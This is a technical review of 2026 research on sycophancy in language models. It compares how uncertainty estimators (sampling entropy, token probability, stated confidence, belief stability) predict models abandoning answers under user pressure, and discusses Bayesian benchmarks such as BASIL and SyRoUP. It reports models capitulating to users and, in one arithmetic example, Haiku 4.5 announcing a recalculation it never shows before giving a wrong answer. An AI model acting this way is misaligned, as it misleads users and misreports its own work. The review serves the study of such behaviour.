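Across the ten models, rankings under different opinion lines had an average correlation of 0.82, and rankings under different dispute lines had an average correlation of 0.88. The average correlation between rankings under an opinion line and rankings under a dispute line was −0.01. When only two verdicts are possible, telling a model that its answer is not right implies the other verdict. The difference therefore can't come from only one of the two kinds of line indicating a particular answer.

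*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that three small open models followed the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often when an otherwise identical objection named an answer. Huang and Zhang's opinion and dispute lines differ both in how confident the user sounds and in whether they name an answer, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.

The two families produced more similar rankings when the models had to reply yes or no. The average correlation between an opinion and a dispute rose to 0.65. Much of this increase may come from the format, because pressure also made models more inclined to say "no", regardless of the verdict that "no" expressed. Huang and Zhang detected this by asking both whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of these, so they measure the bias as

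$$\beta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“wrong?”}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“acceptable?”}) - 1$$

Under the most confident opinion, β fell by 26.4 points in Sonnet 4.6. In a study that used only one of the two questions, half of that shift, about 13 points, would appear as a change of verdict. When the team counted only the question on which a flip required a "yes", the correlation between the families was 0.34. They treat the range from 0.34 to 0.65 as the uncertainty in the result.

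Changing the reply format also shrank some effects much more than others. Haiku 4.5's response to the mild dispute fell from 21.7 points in free text to 4.2 with yes/no replies. Across the three formats (free text, yes/no and lettered options), model rankings were similar under opinion lines, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93, but less similar under dispute lines, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.63.

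This is a problem for a researcher who estimates uncertainty in one format and measures flips in another. Suppose a model answers "no" in 21 of 21 draws when asked whether an action was wrong, and "no" in 21 of 21 when asked whether it was acceptable. Each set alone gives *u* = 0, but converting the answers into verdicts and pooling them gives an even split between "wrong" and "acceptable", so *u* = 1. The model consistently answers "no" but has no settled verdict, so a flip in free text would not mean that it had lost a firm judgement.

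At least one deployed model came close to this. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) asked ten models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the two rates of "yes" added up to about 9%. Sampling agreement would have been high on either question alone. Free-text decisions did better. After a second model sorted them into verdicts, their median correlation with the models' ratings on numerical scales was 0.87.

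Agreement across samples carries some information about stability across formats. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models, in five equivalent formats, whether an AI agent should go ahead with an action or check with the user first. Models that more often gave the same answer across five repeated trials also shifted less between formats (rank correlation −0.733). But this correlation compares models, not individual questions, and the largest shift for a single model was 52.5 points.

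It is safest to measure uncertainty in the same format as the flip. SycoLens does this for free text, since its 21 draws and its free-text replays all end in the same kind of verdict line, but its yes/no results still rely on the free-text draws. The position of an instruction is also part of the format. When Gupta and colleagues moved the request for a single-letter answer from the user's objection into the original question, caving on the same 36 questions rose by 19.0 points in one model and fell by 7.8 in another. Taking more samples doesn't remove the error from this kind of format mismatch.

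### Corrections and capitulations

The moral questions can't show whether a changed answer is better, so Huang and Zhang also tested six models on arithmetic. Each task describes two counters that a fixed rule updates each round. In one example, the model must say whether the first counter is above or below 93.5 after 54 rounds. The value is 87, so "smaller" is correct.

Correct and wrong answers need a fair comparison, because models tend to return to their usual answer. If a model is usually right, its wrong answers are minority answers, and it may drop them for that reason alone. The study therefore takes the effect of pressure on wrong answers minus its effect on correct ones, and calculates this separately for tasks the model usually gets right ($T_+$) and tasks it usually gets wrong ($T_-$). The truth effect is the average:

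$$\tau = \frac{T_+ + T_-}{2}$$

If the pull towards the usual answer raises $T_+$ by as much as it lowers $T_-$, it cancels in their sum. Under the mild opinion, Sonnet 4.6 had a $T_+$ of 60.7 points and a $T_-$ of 41.4 points, so pressure undid its wrong answers much more than its correct ones, whichever answer was usual. The next table compares Sonnet 4.6 with Haiku 4.5, in percentage points. A reply counts as recalculating if it includes at least three intermediate values.

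| | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flips from replies that recalculate, mild opinion | 29.7 | 12.3 |
| Flips from replies that don't, mild opinion | 2.2 | 51.3 |
| Truth effect, mild opinion | +51.1 | −16.5 |
| Truth effect, mild dispute | +65.2 | +4.3 |

Sonnet 4.6 mostly treated the user's line as a request to check its work. It recalculated in 15% of control replies and in 70% to 91% of replies to four of the six civil objections, and at least 84% of those recalculations ended on the correct side. When the user claimed to be certain, it recalculated less and often switched without showing any work, although it still moved mainly towards the truth. Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more than wrong ones under the mild opinion. In the 54-round example, it announced that it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new wrong value of 94 on the user's side of the threshold.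 (Its small positive truth effect under the mild dispute is within the margin of error.)

An uncertainty estimate can't distinguish these two kinds of flip, since a model may be equally unsure before it corrects a mistake and before it gives in. The same *u* also doesn't mean that a model is equally ready to yield on different tasks. Near the boundary, the mild opinion moved GPT-5 mini 60.9 points more on moral questions than on arithmetic.

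The text of the earlier answer also changes the result, even when the question and its *u* stay the same. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic answers with prepared texts. Pressure overturned a correct answer in an extra 17% to 32% of replays when the text gave only the value and the verdict, but in only an extra 4% to 6% when it included the full derivation. Under the mild dispute, the model corrected a wrong answer 29 percentage points less often when the text included a derivation with one wrong step leading to it than when the text gave no derivation.

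For the same reason, a lower flip rate is not always an improvement. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had models reflect before revising an answer in response to simulated peers. Reflection reduced harmful revisions from 63.9% to 41.2% when all the peers were wrong, but it also reduced beneficial revisions from 52.7% to 33.4% when all the peers were right. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, likewise found that models willing to update do not necessarily update selectively.

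## Token probability and stated confidence as predictors of yielding

MUSE and SycoLens both measured uncertainty by asking a model the same question many times, and both found that models yielded more often on questions where their answers varied. Other studies from 2026 used token probability, stated confidence or a probe, and some of them found only a weak link between confidence and yielding. If the choice of measure caused this difference in results, a researcher could make uncertainty look central or irrelevant to sycophancy by switching measures.

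### Repeated assertions with no speaker

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from seven sets. They read the probabilities of the option letters at the point where the model answers, rescaled them to sum to 1, and took the highest as the model's confidence. They then left the answer in the conversation, added six lines of text and asked again. In the main condition, every line asserted the wrong option that the model had rated most likely, without naming a speaker. Other versions attributed the claim to numbered people, named peers or a panel of expert professors. The models always gave their most likely letter, so random sampling could not change an answer.

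With no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. The rate was 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check, 57.4% with numbered people and 79.4% with the expert panel. Most of the yielding therefore did not depend on attributing the claim to a speaker. The models switched answers 25.7% of the time even when the six lines repeated the correct answer they had just given.

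Initial confidence was a weak predictor of which answers would flip. Across the 42 combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC was 0.62, and values ranged from below chance to about 0.9. With no speaker, 77.3% of correct answers with an initial probability below 0.9 flipped, as did 52% to 70% of those above 0.99.

The strength of the pressure may explain much of this. Among the answers that flipped, the original answer started with an average probability of 0.90 and the asserted option with 0.06, a lead of about 2.7 in log-odds. The six lines raised the asserted option to about 0.85. Even if the original answer kept all of the remaining 0.15, the log-odds moved by about 4.4, nearly the whole lead of an answer at 0.99 (4.6). This estimate is rough because it uses averages and covers only answers that flipped. But pressure that strong will overturn many confident answers as well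 as uncertain ones, so confidence can do little to predict which answers flip. Leads within the group above 0.99 also differ more than the probabilities suggest, since a probability of 0.991 is a lead of 4.7 and one of 0.999999 is a lead of 13.8.

After a flip, the models gave their new wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, and more than 0.9 in 77.1% of cases. Hu and Qu also report that rescaling the scores with a different temperature never restored the original answer, which was certain to happen because dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change their order.

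### One link, two statistics

An AUROC of 0.62 looks much weaker than the results from MUSE, where Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the economics questions with zero entropy and 77.2% of the others. The two figures are on different scales, though. When a measure only sorts answers into certain and uncertain, its AUROC for predicting flips is

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + P(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{flip}) - P(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{hold})\right]$$

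Only about 4% of Llama's economics questions had any entropy. These questions accounted for 32% of its flips and 1% of the answers it kept, so the AUROC is about 0.66, despite the 70-point gap in flip rate between questions with and without entropy. The same calculation gives 0.62 for GPT-5.4 on business questions and 0.52 for Gemma 3 27B on diagnosis. Ranking the questions by their exact entropy might raise these values somewhat, but on this evidence sampling entropy did not clearly predict flips better than letter probability did.

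There is also little reason to expect a difference, because the two estimators nearly coincide when a model answers directly with one letter. If the two studies' results differ, the cause is more likely to be the models, the questions or the pressure than the estimator.

### Reasoning models under repeated challenge

Token probability is harder to interpret in models that reason at length, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine such models on 700 four-option questions. After each correct first answer, the model received eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim of expertise and the suggestion of a specific wrong answer.

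To measure confidence, the team had the model state its choice in the form "The correct answer: X" and took the geometric mean of the token probabilities in that phrase. They count five tokens, of which only the last depends on the answer. If the model writes the other four with near certainty, the score is

$$C \approx p_X^{1/5}$$

where $p_X$ is the probability of the letter. A letter with a probability of 0.5 then scores 0.87. The reported scores averaged 93.5% and ranged from 75% to 100%. On the same assumption, a score of 93.5% corresponds to a letter probability of 0.71, and the lowest score corresponds to 0.24, about the chance rate for four options. Li and colleagues attribute the narrow cluster of high scores to overconfidence that builds up during long reasoning, but the formula alone could produce much of it.

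The formula does not change the order of the scores, so it can't explain why they predicted correctness so poorly, with an AUROC of 0.57 and a correlation of 0.07. Neither figure concerns flips. For those, Li and colleagues divided the correct answers into three groups by confidence:

| Initial confidence | Answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 193 | 9.3% |
| Middle third | 193 | 6.7% |
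| Highest third | 193 | 6.2% |

The group sizes match the number of questions that GPT-5.1 answered correctly at the start, so the figures probably come from that model alone. They correspond to 18, 13 and 12 flips in the three groups. The flip rates of the lowest and highest groups differ by 3.1 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.3 points. The data are therefore compatible with no link between confidence and flipping, but also with low-confidence answers flipping twice as often as high-confidence ones. Ranking answers by confidence group predicts flips with an AUROC of about 0.55.

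GPT-5.1 was one of the steadiest models in the study, so it is a poor model for testing whether confidence predicts yielding. A model like Claude 4.5, which changed its answer at least once on 347 of the 664 questions it first got right, would provide many more changes to predict. GPT-5.1's steadiness also limits a second test, in which the team inserted confidence scores into the conversation, a method that had steadied older models. Accuracy was already 98.5% without scores, which left little room for improvement. Random scores did slightly better than measured ones (98.9% against 98.3%).

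### Stated confidence under staged persuasion

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) report a clearer link between stated confidence and yielding. They asked GPT-4o-mini and five open models yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and hateful language. They then argued for the opposite answer in four consecutive messages, often with invented evidence. After each message, they checked the model's answer in a separate exchange that they kept out of the conversation. In one version of the experiment, the model also rated its confidence from 0 to 5.

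Answers that started at 1 to 3 fell quickly, often to near zero by the second message, while those that started at 4 or 5 declined gradually. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because an answer that starts at 2 will reach zero sooner than one that starts at 5 even if each message lowers both by the same amount. The curves also combine results from very different models. Averaged over the three subjects, GPT-4o-mini resisted the standard messages in 71.7% of cases and Llama 3.2 3B in 3.5%. If the weaker models also stated lower confidence, the curves would show a link between confidence and yielding even if there were none within any single model. Calculating flip rates by starting confidence separately for each model would avoid both problems.

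Huang and colleagues used a second confidence measure to filter questions, keeping only those that GPT-4o answered with a token probability of at least 95%. This removed 14% to 44% of each set. The other models may still have been unsure of their answers, since SycoLens found that a question can be ambiguous for one model but not for another.

Asking models to state their confidence also changed how often they yielded, lowering resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. On the questions about hateful language, Qwen 2.5 7B resisted the standard messages in 61.1% of cases without the confidence request and in 4.9% with it. On general facts, however, the request raised Mistral 7B's resistance by 36 percentage points. Reading token probabilities doesn't add any text to the conversation, so a study that switches between token probability and stated confidence may also change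 how often its models yield.

Hedging words in a model's answer are another signal, and measuring them needs no extra question. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after the models had answered correctly. The answers that later flipped contained more hedging words than the ones the models kept. But flip rates ranged from 17.5% to 97.3% across models, so much of that difference could come from a few models that both hedge more and yield more than the rest.

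### Stability among a model's other beliefs

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, argue that confidence in a single claim leaves out how the claim fits with the other claims the model accepts. Suppose a model assigns the same probability to Paris being in France and Oslo being in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway then looks more fragile than its belief that Paris is in France.

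Their method starts with a probe that reads the model's hidden states and gives each statement a probability of being true, false or neither. Statements about invented cities, drugs and words serve as examples of "neither". If "true" is the most probable class, the statement counts as a belief, and the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs becomes the threshold *t*. Let *X* be the set of statements that the probe does not classify as false. For each belief *P* and every other statement *x* in *X*, a second probe reads the sentence "Given *x*, *P*" and estimates the probability of *P* given *x*. The graded stability of *P* is the share of those statements that leave it above the threshold:

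$$\gamma(P) = \frac{|\{x \in X \setminus \{P\} : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}|}{|X \setminus \{P\}|}$$

A belief that stays above *t* alongside 900 of 1,200 other statements has a stability of 0.75. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of drugs. A belief's probability explained somewhat less than half of the variation in its stability.

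Most of the statements in *X* are irrelevant to *P*. For example, the location of an Indian city is not evidence about Oslo. A rational reasoner's stability would therefore be close to 1 for nearly every belief. A low value may reflect how easily extra text disturbs the model's representation of *P* more than it reflects conflict among the model's beliefs. This could still be relevant to yielding, because a user's objection is also extra text.

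To test this, Dies and colleagues took 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and paired beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. The average difference in probability within pairs was at most 0.0055 for any model and subject. The model judged each statement true or false and then received three mild objections, such as "I'm not convinced". If $u_k$ is the probability of its original judgement after *k* objections, the movement is

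$$M = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} |u_k - u_{k-1}|$$

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (10 of 12 for each subject). The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for words, or about one to three percentage points per objection. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one, and it included zero in the other 24. When the conditional probabilities were estimated a second way, the less stable beliefs moved more in 26 of the 36. The effect was weaker in base models. Because *M* counts movement in either direction, these results don't show that less stable beliefs flip more often.

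Beliefs matched on probability may also have differed in how sure the model was of them. The probability of a belief comes from one probe reading, while its stability summarizes a thousand or more. Averaging reduces random error, so stability could be a more reliable measure of how sure the model is. The less stable belief in a pair would then move more because the model was less sure of it from the start. Dies and colleagues recorded $u_0$, the probability of the model's first judgement in the conversation. Matching the beliefs on $u_0$ as well would test this explanation.

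### Predicting the same flips with several measures

| Study | Measure | Pressure | Link with yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Entropy of repeated answers | A new wrong option, offered neutrally | AUROC 0.52 to 0.66 in three cases (calculated) |
| Hu and Qu | Probability of the letter | Six assertions of a wrong option | AUROC 0.62 (median) |
| Li and colleagues | Probability of the answer phrase | Eight varied challenges | AUROC about 0.55 (calculated) |
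| Huang and colleagues | Stated confidence, 0 to 5 | Four persuasive messages | Faster collapse from low starting values |
| Dies and colleagues | Stability, matched on probability | Three mild objections | More movement in 30 of 36 combinations |

Each of these studies used a different combination of models, questions and pressure, and those differences can easily affect the results more than the choice of estimator does. When Nikeghbal and colleagues exchanged arguments between models, which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variance in flip rates. Across their whole study, models gave up 20.9% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. The clearer pattern for stated confidence might therefore come from the persuasive messages or the choice of models.

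A direct comparison would test how well several estimators predict the same flips, and none of the five studies does this. A researcher would use the same models, questions and objections for every estimator, and take every measure before the objection. They would compute token probability from the prompt that produced the answer, and collect stated confidence and repeated answers in separate copies of the conversation. The questions should have short free-text answers, so that the measure based on repeated answers can differ from token probability. The objection should overturn roughly half of the answers, and the researcher should also run each conversation without it.

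The researcher could then compare the AUROCs within each model, though this takes many flips. With the 43 flips in Li and colleagues' three groups, the margin of error on an AUROC is about 0.09, while 500 flips and 500 held answers would reduce it to about 0.035. To see whether a study's conclusion depends on the estimator, the researcher could also calculate the flip rate among the most confident third of answers under each measure. Using thirds avoids treating 0.99 on one scale as equal to 0.99 on another.

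Hu and Qu came close to running part of this test. They asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 with each answer, but used it only to check the reply's format. Comparing those ratings with the letter probabilities would test two estimators on the same flips. The result might not carry over to larger models, because models of the size they tested tend to give near-maximum confidence ratings whatever the question.

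## Judging belief change when confidence is measured after the user speaks

Flip rates count every changed answer the same way, whether or not the user gave a good reason for the change. A model given a good reason to doubt its answer should become less sure of it or drop it. Some researchers therefore call a change sycophantic only if it goes beyond what the evidence warrants. To apply this definition, they need to know how sure the model was before the user spoke, how strong the user's evidence was, and how sure the model was afterwards.

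The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a consistent reasoner assigns to a claim *X* after learning evidence *E*. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(X \mid E)}{1-P(X \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid X)}{P(E \mid \neg X)} \times \frac{P(X)}{1-P(X)}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is 2 if the evidence is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false.

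Suppose a user offers evidence of that strength and the model ends at 0.90. Whether it moved too far depends on the estimate of its starting confidence, even though the conversation is the same. If one estimator gives 0.60, the evidence doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3, the warranted probability is 0.75, and the model has moved 0.15 too far. If another gives 0.80, the odds rise from 4 to 8, the warranted probability is 0.89, and the model has moved only about 0.01 too far. If a third gives 0.85, the warranted probability is 0.92, and the model seems to have given the evidence too little weight.

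In log-odds, the excess is the final value minus the starting value minus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so an estimator that overstates the starting and final values by the same amount still gives the right excess. The estimators in the example give different excesses because their starting values differ while their final values match. This can easily happen when confidence clusters near the top of the scale.

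### Bayesian consistency in BASIL

BASIL, a framework for separating sycophancy from rational updating, takes three probabilities from the model: how likely *X* is, how likely *E* would be if *X* were true, and how likely *E* would be if *X* were false. Bayes' rule then gives $P^*$, the probability of *X* given *E* that is consistent with them. The method doesn't need a known correct answer, so it also works for moral questions.

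BASIL then asks directly for the probability of *X* given *E*, in three versions. The baseline version asks the model to suppose that *E* happens. In the third-party version, a named person believes *X* because of *E*, and in the user version, the user does. The descriptive measure of sycophancy is the difference in log-odds between the user version and one of the other two:

$$S = \log\frac{P_{\text{user}}}{1-P_{\text{user}}} - \log\frac{P_{\text{ref}}}{1-P_{\text{ref}}}$$

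The normative measure is the change in the typical distance from $P^*$ over *n* questions:

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (P^* - P_{\text{user}})^2} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (P^* - P_{\text{ref}})^2}$$

Only the normative measure depends on the starting value. Suppose the model in the example gives 0.85 in the third-party version and 0.90 in the user version. The descriptive score is 0.46 for any starting value. If the starting value is 0.60, $P^*$ is 0.75, and the user's opinion increases the error from 0.10 to 0.15. If the starting value is 0.80, $P^*$ is 0.89, and the same opinion reduces the error from 0.04 to 0.01.

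BASIL tested six models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on three tasks. The models predicted how an unfinished conversation would end, judged whether an action was moral, and judged whether behaviour was socially acceptable without being told the country. In the third task, the evidence was the country's name. In the other two, a language model wrote the evidence. A colleague of the research team checked 30 examples and approved 80% to 84% of them.

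When asked for a single probability, every model moved towards the user's belief relative to the baseline. The log-odds shifts ranged from 0.15 in Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.54 and 0.76 respectively. Most of the shift in GPT-4o-mini (0.32 of 0.40) also appeared when a third party held the belief, but none of the shift in Llama 3.2 3B did. Another person's belief can be evidence, so comparing with the third-party condition measures deference to the user better than comparing with the baseline. The normative measure does not allow for this, because $P^*$ reflects only *E*. Any weight the model gives to an opinion therefore counts as a departure from $P^*$, even if the person is usually right.

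The user's belief changed the average error by only −0.03 to +0.06. The team then split the cases by whether the baseline answer was above or below $P^*$. Sycophancy increased the error in the cases above $P^*$ and mostly reduced it in the cases below. The increase is true by definition, because raising a figure that is already too high moves it further from the target, so only its size is informative. The reduction means that a model can look more rational when it defers to the user if it otherwise gives evidence too little weight.

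### Three ways of asking for a probability

The team asked the model for a probability once, asked for it five times, or asked how many times out of ten it would predict *X*. All three are forms of stated confidence, although the last asks the model to predict how often its own samples would agree. Predicted counts were the least consistent with Bayes' rule, with an average baseline error of 0.43 compared with 0.31 for each of the other methods, so the team left them out of most of the analysis. The table gives the shift from the baseline towards the user's belief, in log-odds.

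| Model | Asked once | Asked five times | Predicted count out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | 0.51 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o-mini ranks fourth for sycophancy when the team asks once and first when they ask five times, while Mistral drops from second place to the bottom two. The method also affects whether a remedy seems to work. After the team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the answers it had given that best fit Bayes' rule, its sycophancy score fell from 1.16 to 0.78 when they asked once but rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when they asked five times.

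Recalibration had much less effect. The team adjusted the starting probabilities to match known outcomes and multiplied the later odds by the same factor. This shifts the user version and the baseline equally in log-odds, so the adjustment nearly cancels out. GPT-4o-mini's score with a single question, for example, stayed at 0.40. A constant tendency to state high or low figures therefore cannot explain the disagreements in the table. The team did not test token probability or agreement among actual samples, which might disagree even more.

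### User suggestions and SyRoUP

Comparing confidence before and after a user speaks also assumes that the estimator works equally well in both prompts. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, tested how a user's suggestion affects an estimator's ability to predict whether the answer is right. They used 3,900 reasoning and knowledge questions and 800 unfinished conversations whose outcomes the models had to forecast. The estimators were the model's stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, the token probability of its answer, and that probability when the prompt also asked for confidence.

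To convert a raw score *Z* into a probability of being right, the team used Platt scaling, which fits a straight line in log-odds to a small set of marked answers:

$$\log\frac{\hat{P}}{1-\hat{P}} = \alpha Z + \beta$$

On the forecasting task, all three estimators had better Brier scores when the user made a suggestion. Scores improved by 0.04 to 0.10 when every suggestion was wrong, by 0.12 to 0.13 when every suggestion was right, and by at most 0.04 when suggestions were mixed. Sicilia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to suggestions.

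Another explanation follows from Murphy's formula. If a model follows suggestions that are all right or all wrong, its accuracy moves towards 100% or 0%, and the difficulty term *a*(1 − *a*) shrinks. The Brier score then improves even if the estimator is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The results for the other questions support this explanation. When every suggestion was right, the Brier score for token probability improved by 0.10, yet token probability explained only 2% of the variation in correctness, the lowest share for any mix of suggestions.

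In the preprint of the same paper, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) also varied the user's stated confidence by adding a line in which the user claimed to be about 20% or 80% sure. On the forecasting task, wrong suggestions reduced Qwen2 72B's accuracy by 17 points when the user sounded doubtful and by 20 when the user sounded confident. Smaller models did not reliably give less weight to doubtful suggestions on this task.

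The user's tone also affected how well the estimates predicted correctness, but mainly when it matched how often the user was right. When users who claimed to be 20% sure were right 20% of the time, and those who claimed 80% were right 80% of the time, a doubtful suggestion worsened the Brier score for token probability by 0.015 and a confident one improved it by 0.009. When users were right half the time whatever they claimed, neither tone changed the score by more than about 0.001. Most of the effect seems to come from how often the users were right. The Brier score doesn't measure whether the suggestion raised or lowered the model's confidence.

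The team's remedy, SyRoUP (Sycophancy-Robust Uncertainty Estimation through Platt Scaling), fits a separate line for each kind of user behaviour *u*:

$$\log\frac{\hat{P}}{1-\hat{P}} = (\alpha + \gamma_{2,u})\,Z + (\beta + \gamma_{1,u})$$

SyRoUP distinguishes four cases: the user makes no suggestion, makes one without giving a confidence level, makes one doubtfully, or makes one confidently. Suppose that when the model states a confidence of 8 out of 10, its answers are right 70% of the time without a suggestion and 40% of the time after a doubtful one. Ordinary Platt scaling gives all these answers the same probability, somewhere between those two figures, while SyRoUP can give each group its own.

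For token probability on the reasoning and knowledge questions, SyRoUP raised the share of variation explained from 2.0% to 13.1% when every suggestion was right, but only from 6.5% to 7.3% when every suggestion was wrong. On the preprint's forecasting task, with users whose tone matched their accuracy, the share rose from −0.6% to 5.0% for token probability and from 1.0% to 2.2% for stated confidence. (A negative share means the estimate did worse than a constant guess.) With users whose tone was uninformative, SyRoUP brought no consistent gain, and the share for stated confidence fell from 0.9% to 0.1%.

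SyRoUP can help someone decide whether to trust a model's final answer if future users resemble those in the labeled data. It doesn't estimate what the model would have believed without the suggestion. Much of its gain may come from sycophancy, because a suggestion predicts a correct answer when the model follows its users and they are usually right.

### A visible first answer and an opposing adviser

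Kumaran and colleagues tested for excessive updating by giving a model evidence of a stated strength. In their experiment with latitudes, Gemma 3 12B chose between two options and then received advice from a fictitious language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no visible answer, and Gemma saw either its own first answer or "xx" in its place. They asked Gemma 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions and used the probabilities of the option letters to measure its confidence in its first choice, even if it later switched.

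When an adviser with accuracy *q* disagrees, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the first choice by (1 − *q*)/*q*. A model that is 80% sure and hears a contrary answer from a 70% accurate adviser should end at 63%. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched far more readily:

| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Switching warranted below | Model usually switched below |
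|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

On a question with two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time does no better than chance, so its answer should have no effect. With such an adviser, Gemma still gave up its first choice more than half the time when its confidence was below 0.77. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted after opposing advice, but only 1.10 times as far after supporting advice.

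Seeing its own first answer made the model overconfident and less likely to change that answer. With no advice, its final confidence was 0.21 too high when it could see the answer and almost exactly right when it couldn't. Opposing advice changed 85.0% of hidden answers but only 39.2% of visible ones. This resistance disappeared when researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a similar finding and shows that presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence improves calibration by up to 26%.

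These two biases can offset each other. After opposing advice, final confidence was 0.30 below the Bayesian value when the first answer was hidden and 0.09 above it when the answer was visible. The model still overreacted to the advice in the visible condition, by a factor of about 2 after the team subtracted the boost from seeing its own answer. In an ordinary chat the first answer is visible, so a researcher who compared only final confidence with the Bayesian value would conclude that the model updated slightly too little and miss the overreaction.

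The size of the overreaction also depends on how the researcher converts the model's scores into probabilities. The team divided the scores by a temperature of 3.3, which made confidence match accuracy best on the first-round questions. Suppose confidence on this scale falls from 0.80 to 0.40 when a 70% accurate adviser disagrees. It should have fallen only to 0.63, so the fall is 2.4 times the warranted size. At a temperature of 1, the same scores give a fall from 0.99 to 0.21. The warranted value is then 0.98, so the fall is about 59 times the warranted size. The warranted fall is very small when raw probabilities are close to 1, so almost any change of mind looks like an extreme overreaction.

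BASIL argues that a model's rationality can be tested even if the model is not calibrated, because Bayes' rule concerns how beliefs fit together, not whether they are accurate. That is correct in principle, but the test needs figures that represent the model's beliefs, and calibration at least ties those figures to something observable. In BASIL's experiment, the correction also carried over well to the second prompt: average confidence stayed almost exactly right when the model saw neither its own answer nor any advice.

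Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also kept its answers more often when they were visible, but the team could not compare its updates with Bayes' rule because they lacked access to its token probabilities.

### Stated confidence as evidence of belief

Bayes' rule applies to the probability that a claim is true, but stated confidence may partly measure something else. In Kumaran's later experiment, models rated their answers and then chose whether to show them to a user or abstain. Among the four models that do not reason at length, calibrated token probability predicted correctness better than confidence stated in words, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

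Kumaran also used both measures, together with a numerical rating, to predict each outcome. Token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation in correctness, and the stated ratings added a median of 2%. But for the choice to commit or abstain, the more useful of the two stated ratings alone accounted for a median of 34%, and token probability for 11%.

Token probability predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and the choice (0.63) even after the part explained by stated confidence was removed, as expected of a signal about the truth that also guides behaviour. Stated confidence predicted only the choice once the part explained by token probability was removed. In four reasoning models, for which token probability is a poor standard of comparison, stated confidence predicted the choice better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set,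 by a median of 0.16 in AUROC.

Much of the signal about commitment appears only after the model answers. In Gemma 4 31B, internal activity at the end of the question predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.94 just after the answer. Kumaran altered that activity along a direction associated with stated confidence but not with token probability. Pushing it towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, which suggests that the activity affects the choice.

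If an objection makes a model less willing to stand by an answer, its stated confidence could fall even if its estimate of the truth has not changed. A researcher who applied Bayes' rule to the stated figures would then mistake a loss of commitment for an excessive change of belief. BASIL may be less affected because it asks about claims the model has not given as answers or defended. Kumaran tested only confidence in the model's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probabilities in BASIL also partly reflect commitment.

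### Later confidence as an outcome

Pressure from the user may affect confidence measured after the user speaks, so a study that adjusts for this confidence can remove or distort the effect it is trying to measure. This later measurement can also misrepresent how sure the model was at the start. Hu and Qu's models were highly confident in the wrong answers they had just adopted, so selecting for high confidence at that stage would mean counting many of these answers as firm convictions.

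The later confidence figure is still useful as an outcome, and it can reveal changes that flip rates miss. When Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer and received supporting advice or none, it never switched answers, but its confidence still rose. The figure can't show much of an increase when confidence is already close to 1. Kumaran and colleagues could not tell whether supporting advice had too much influence when the first answer was visible, because confidence in that condition was mostly above 0.9.

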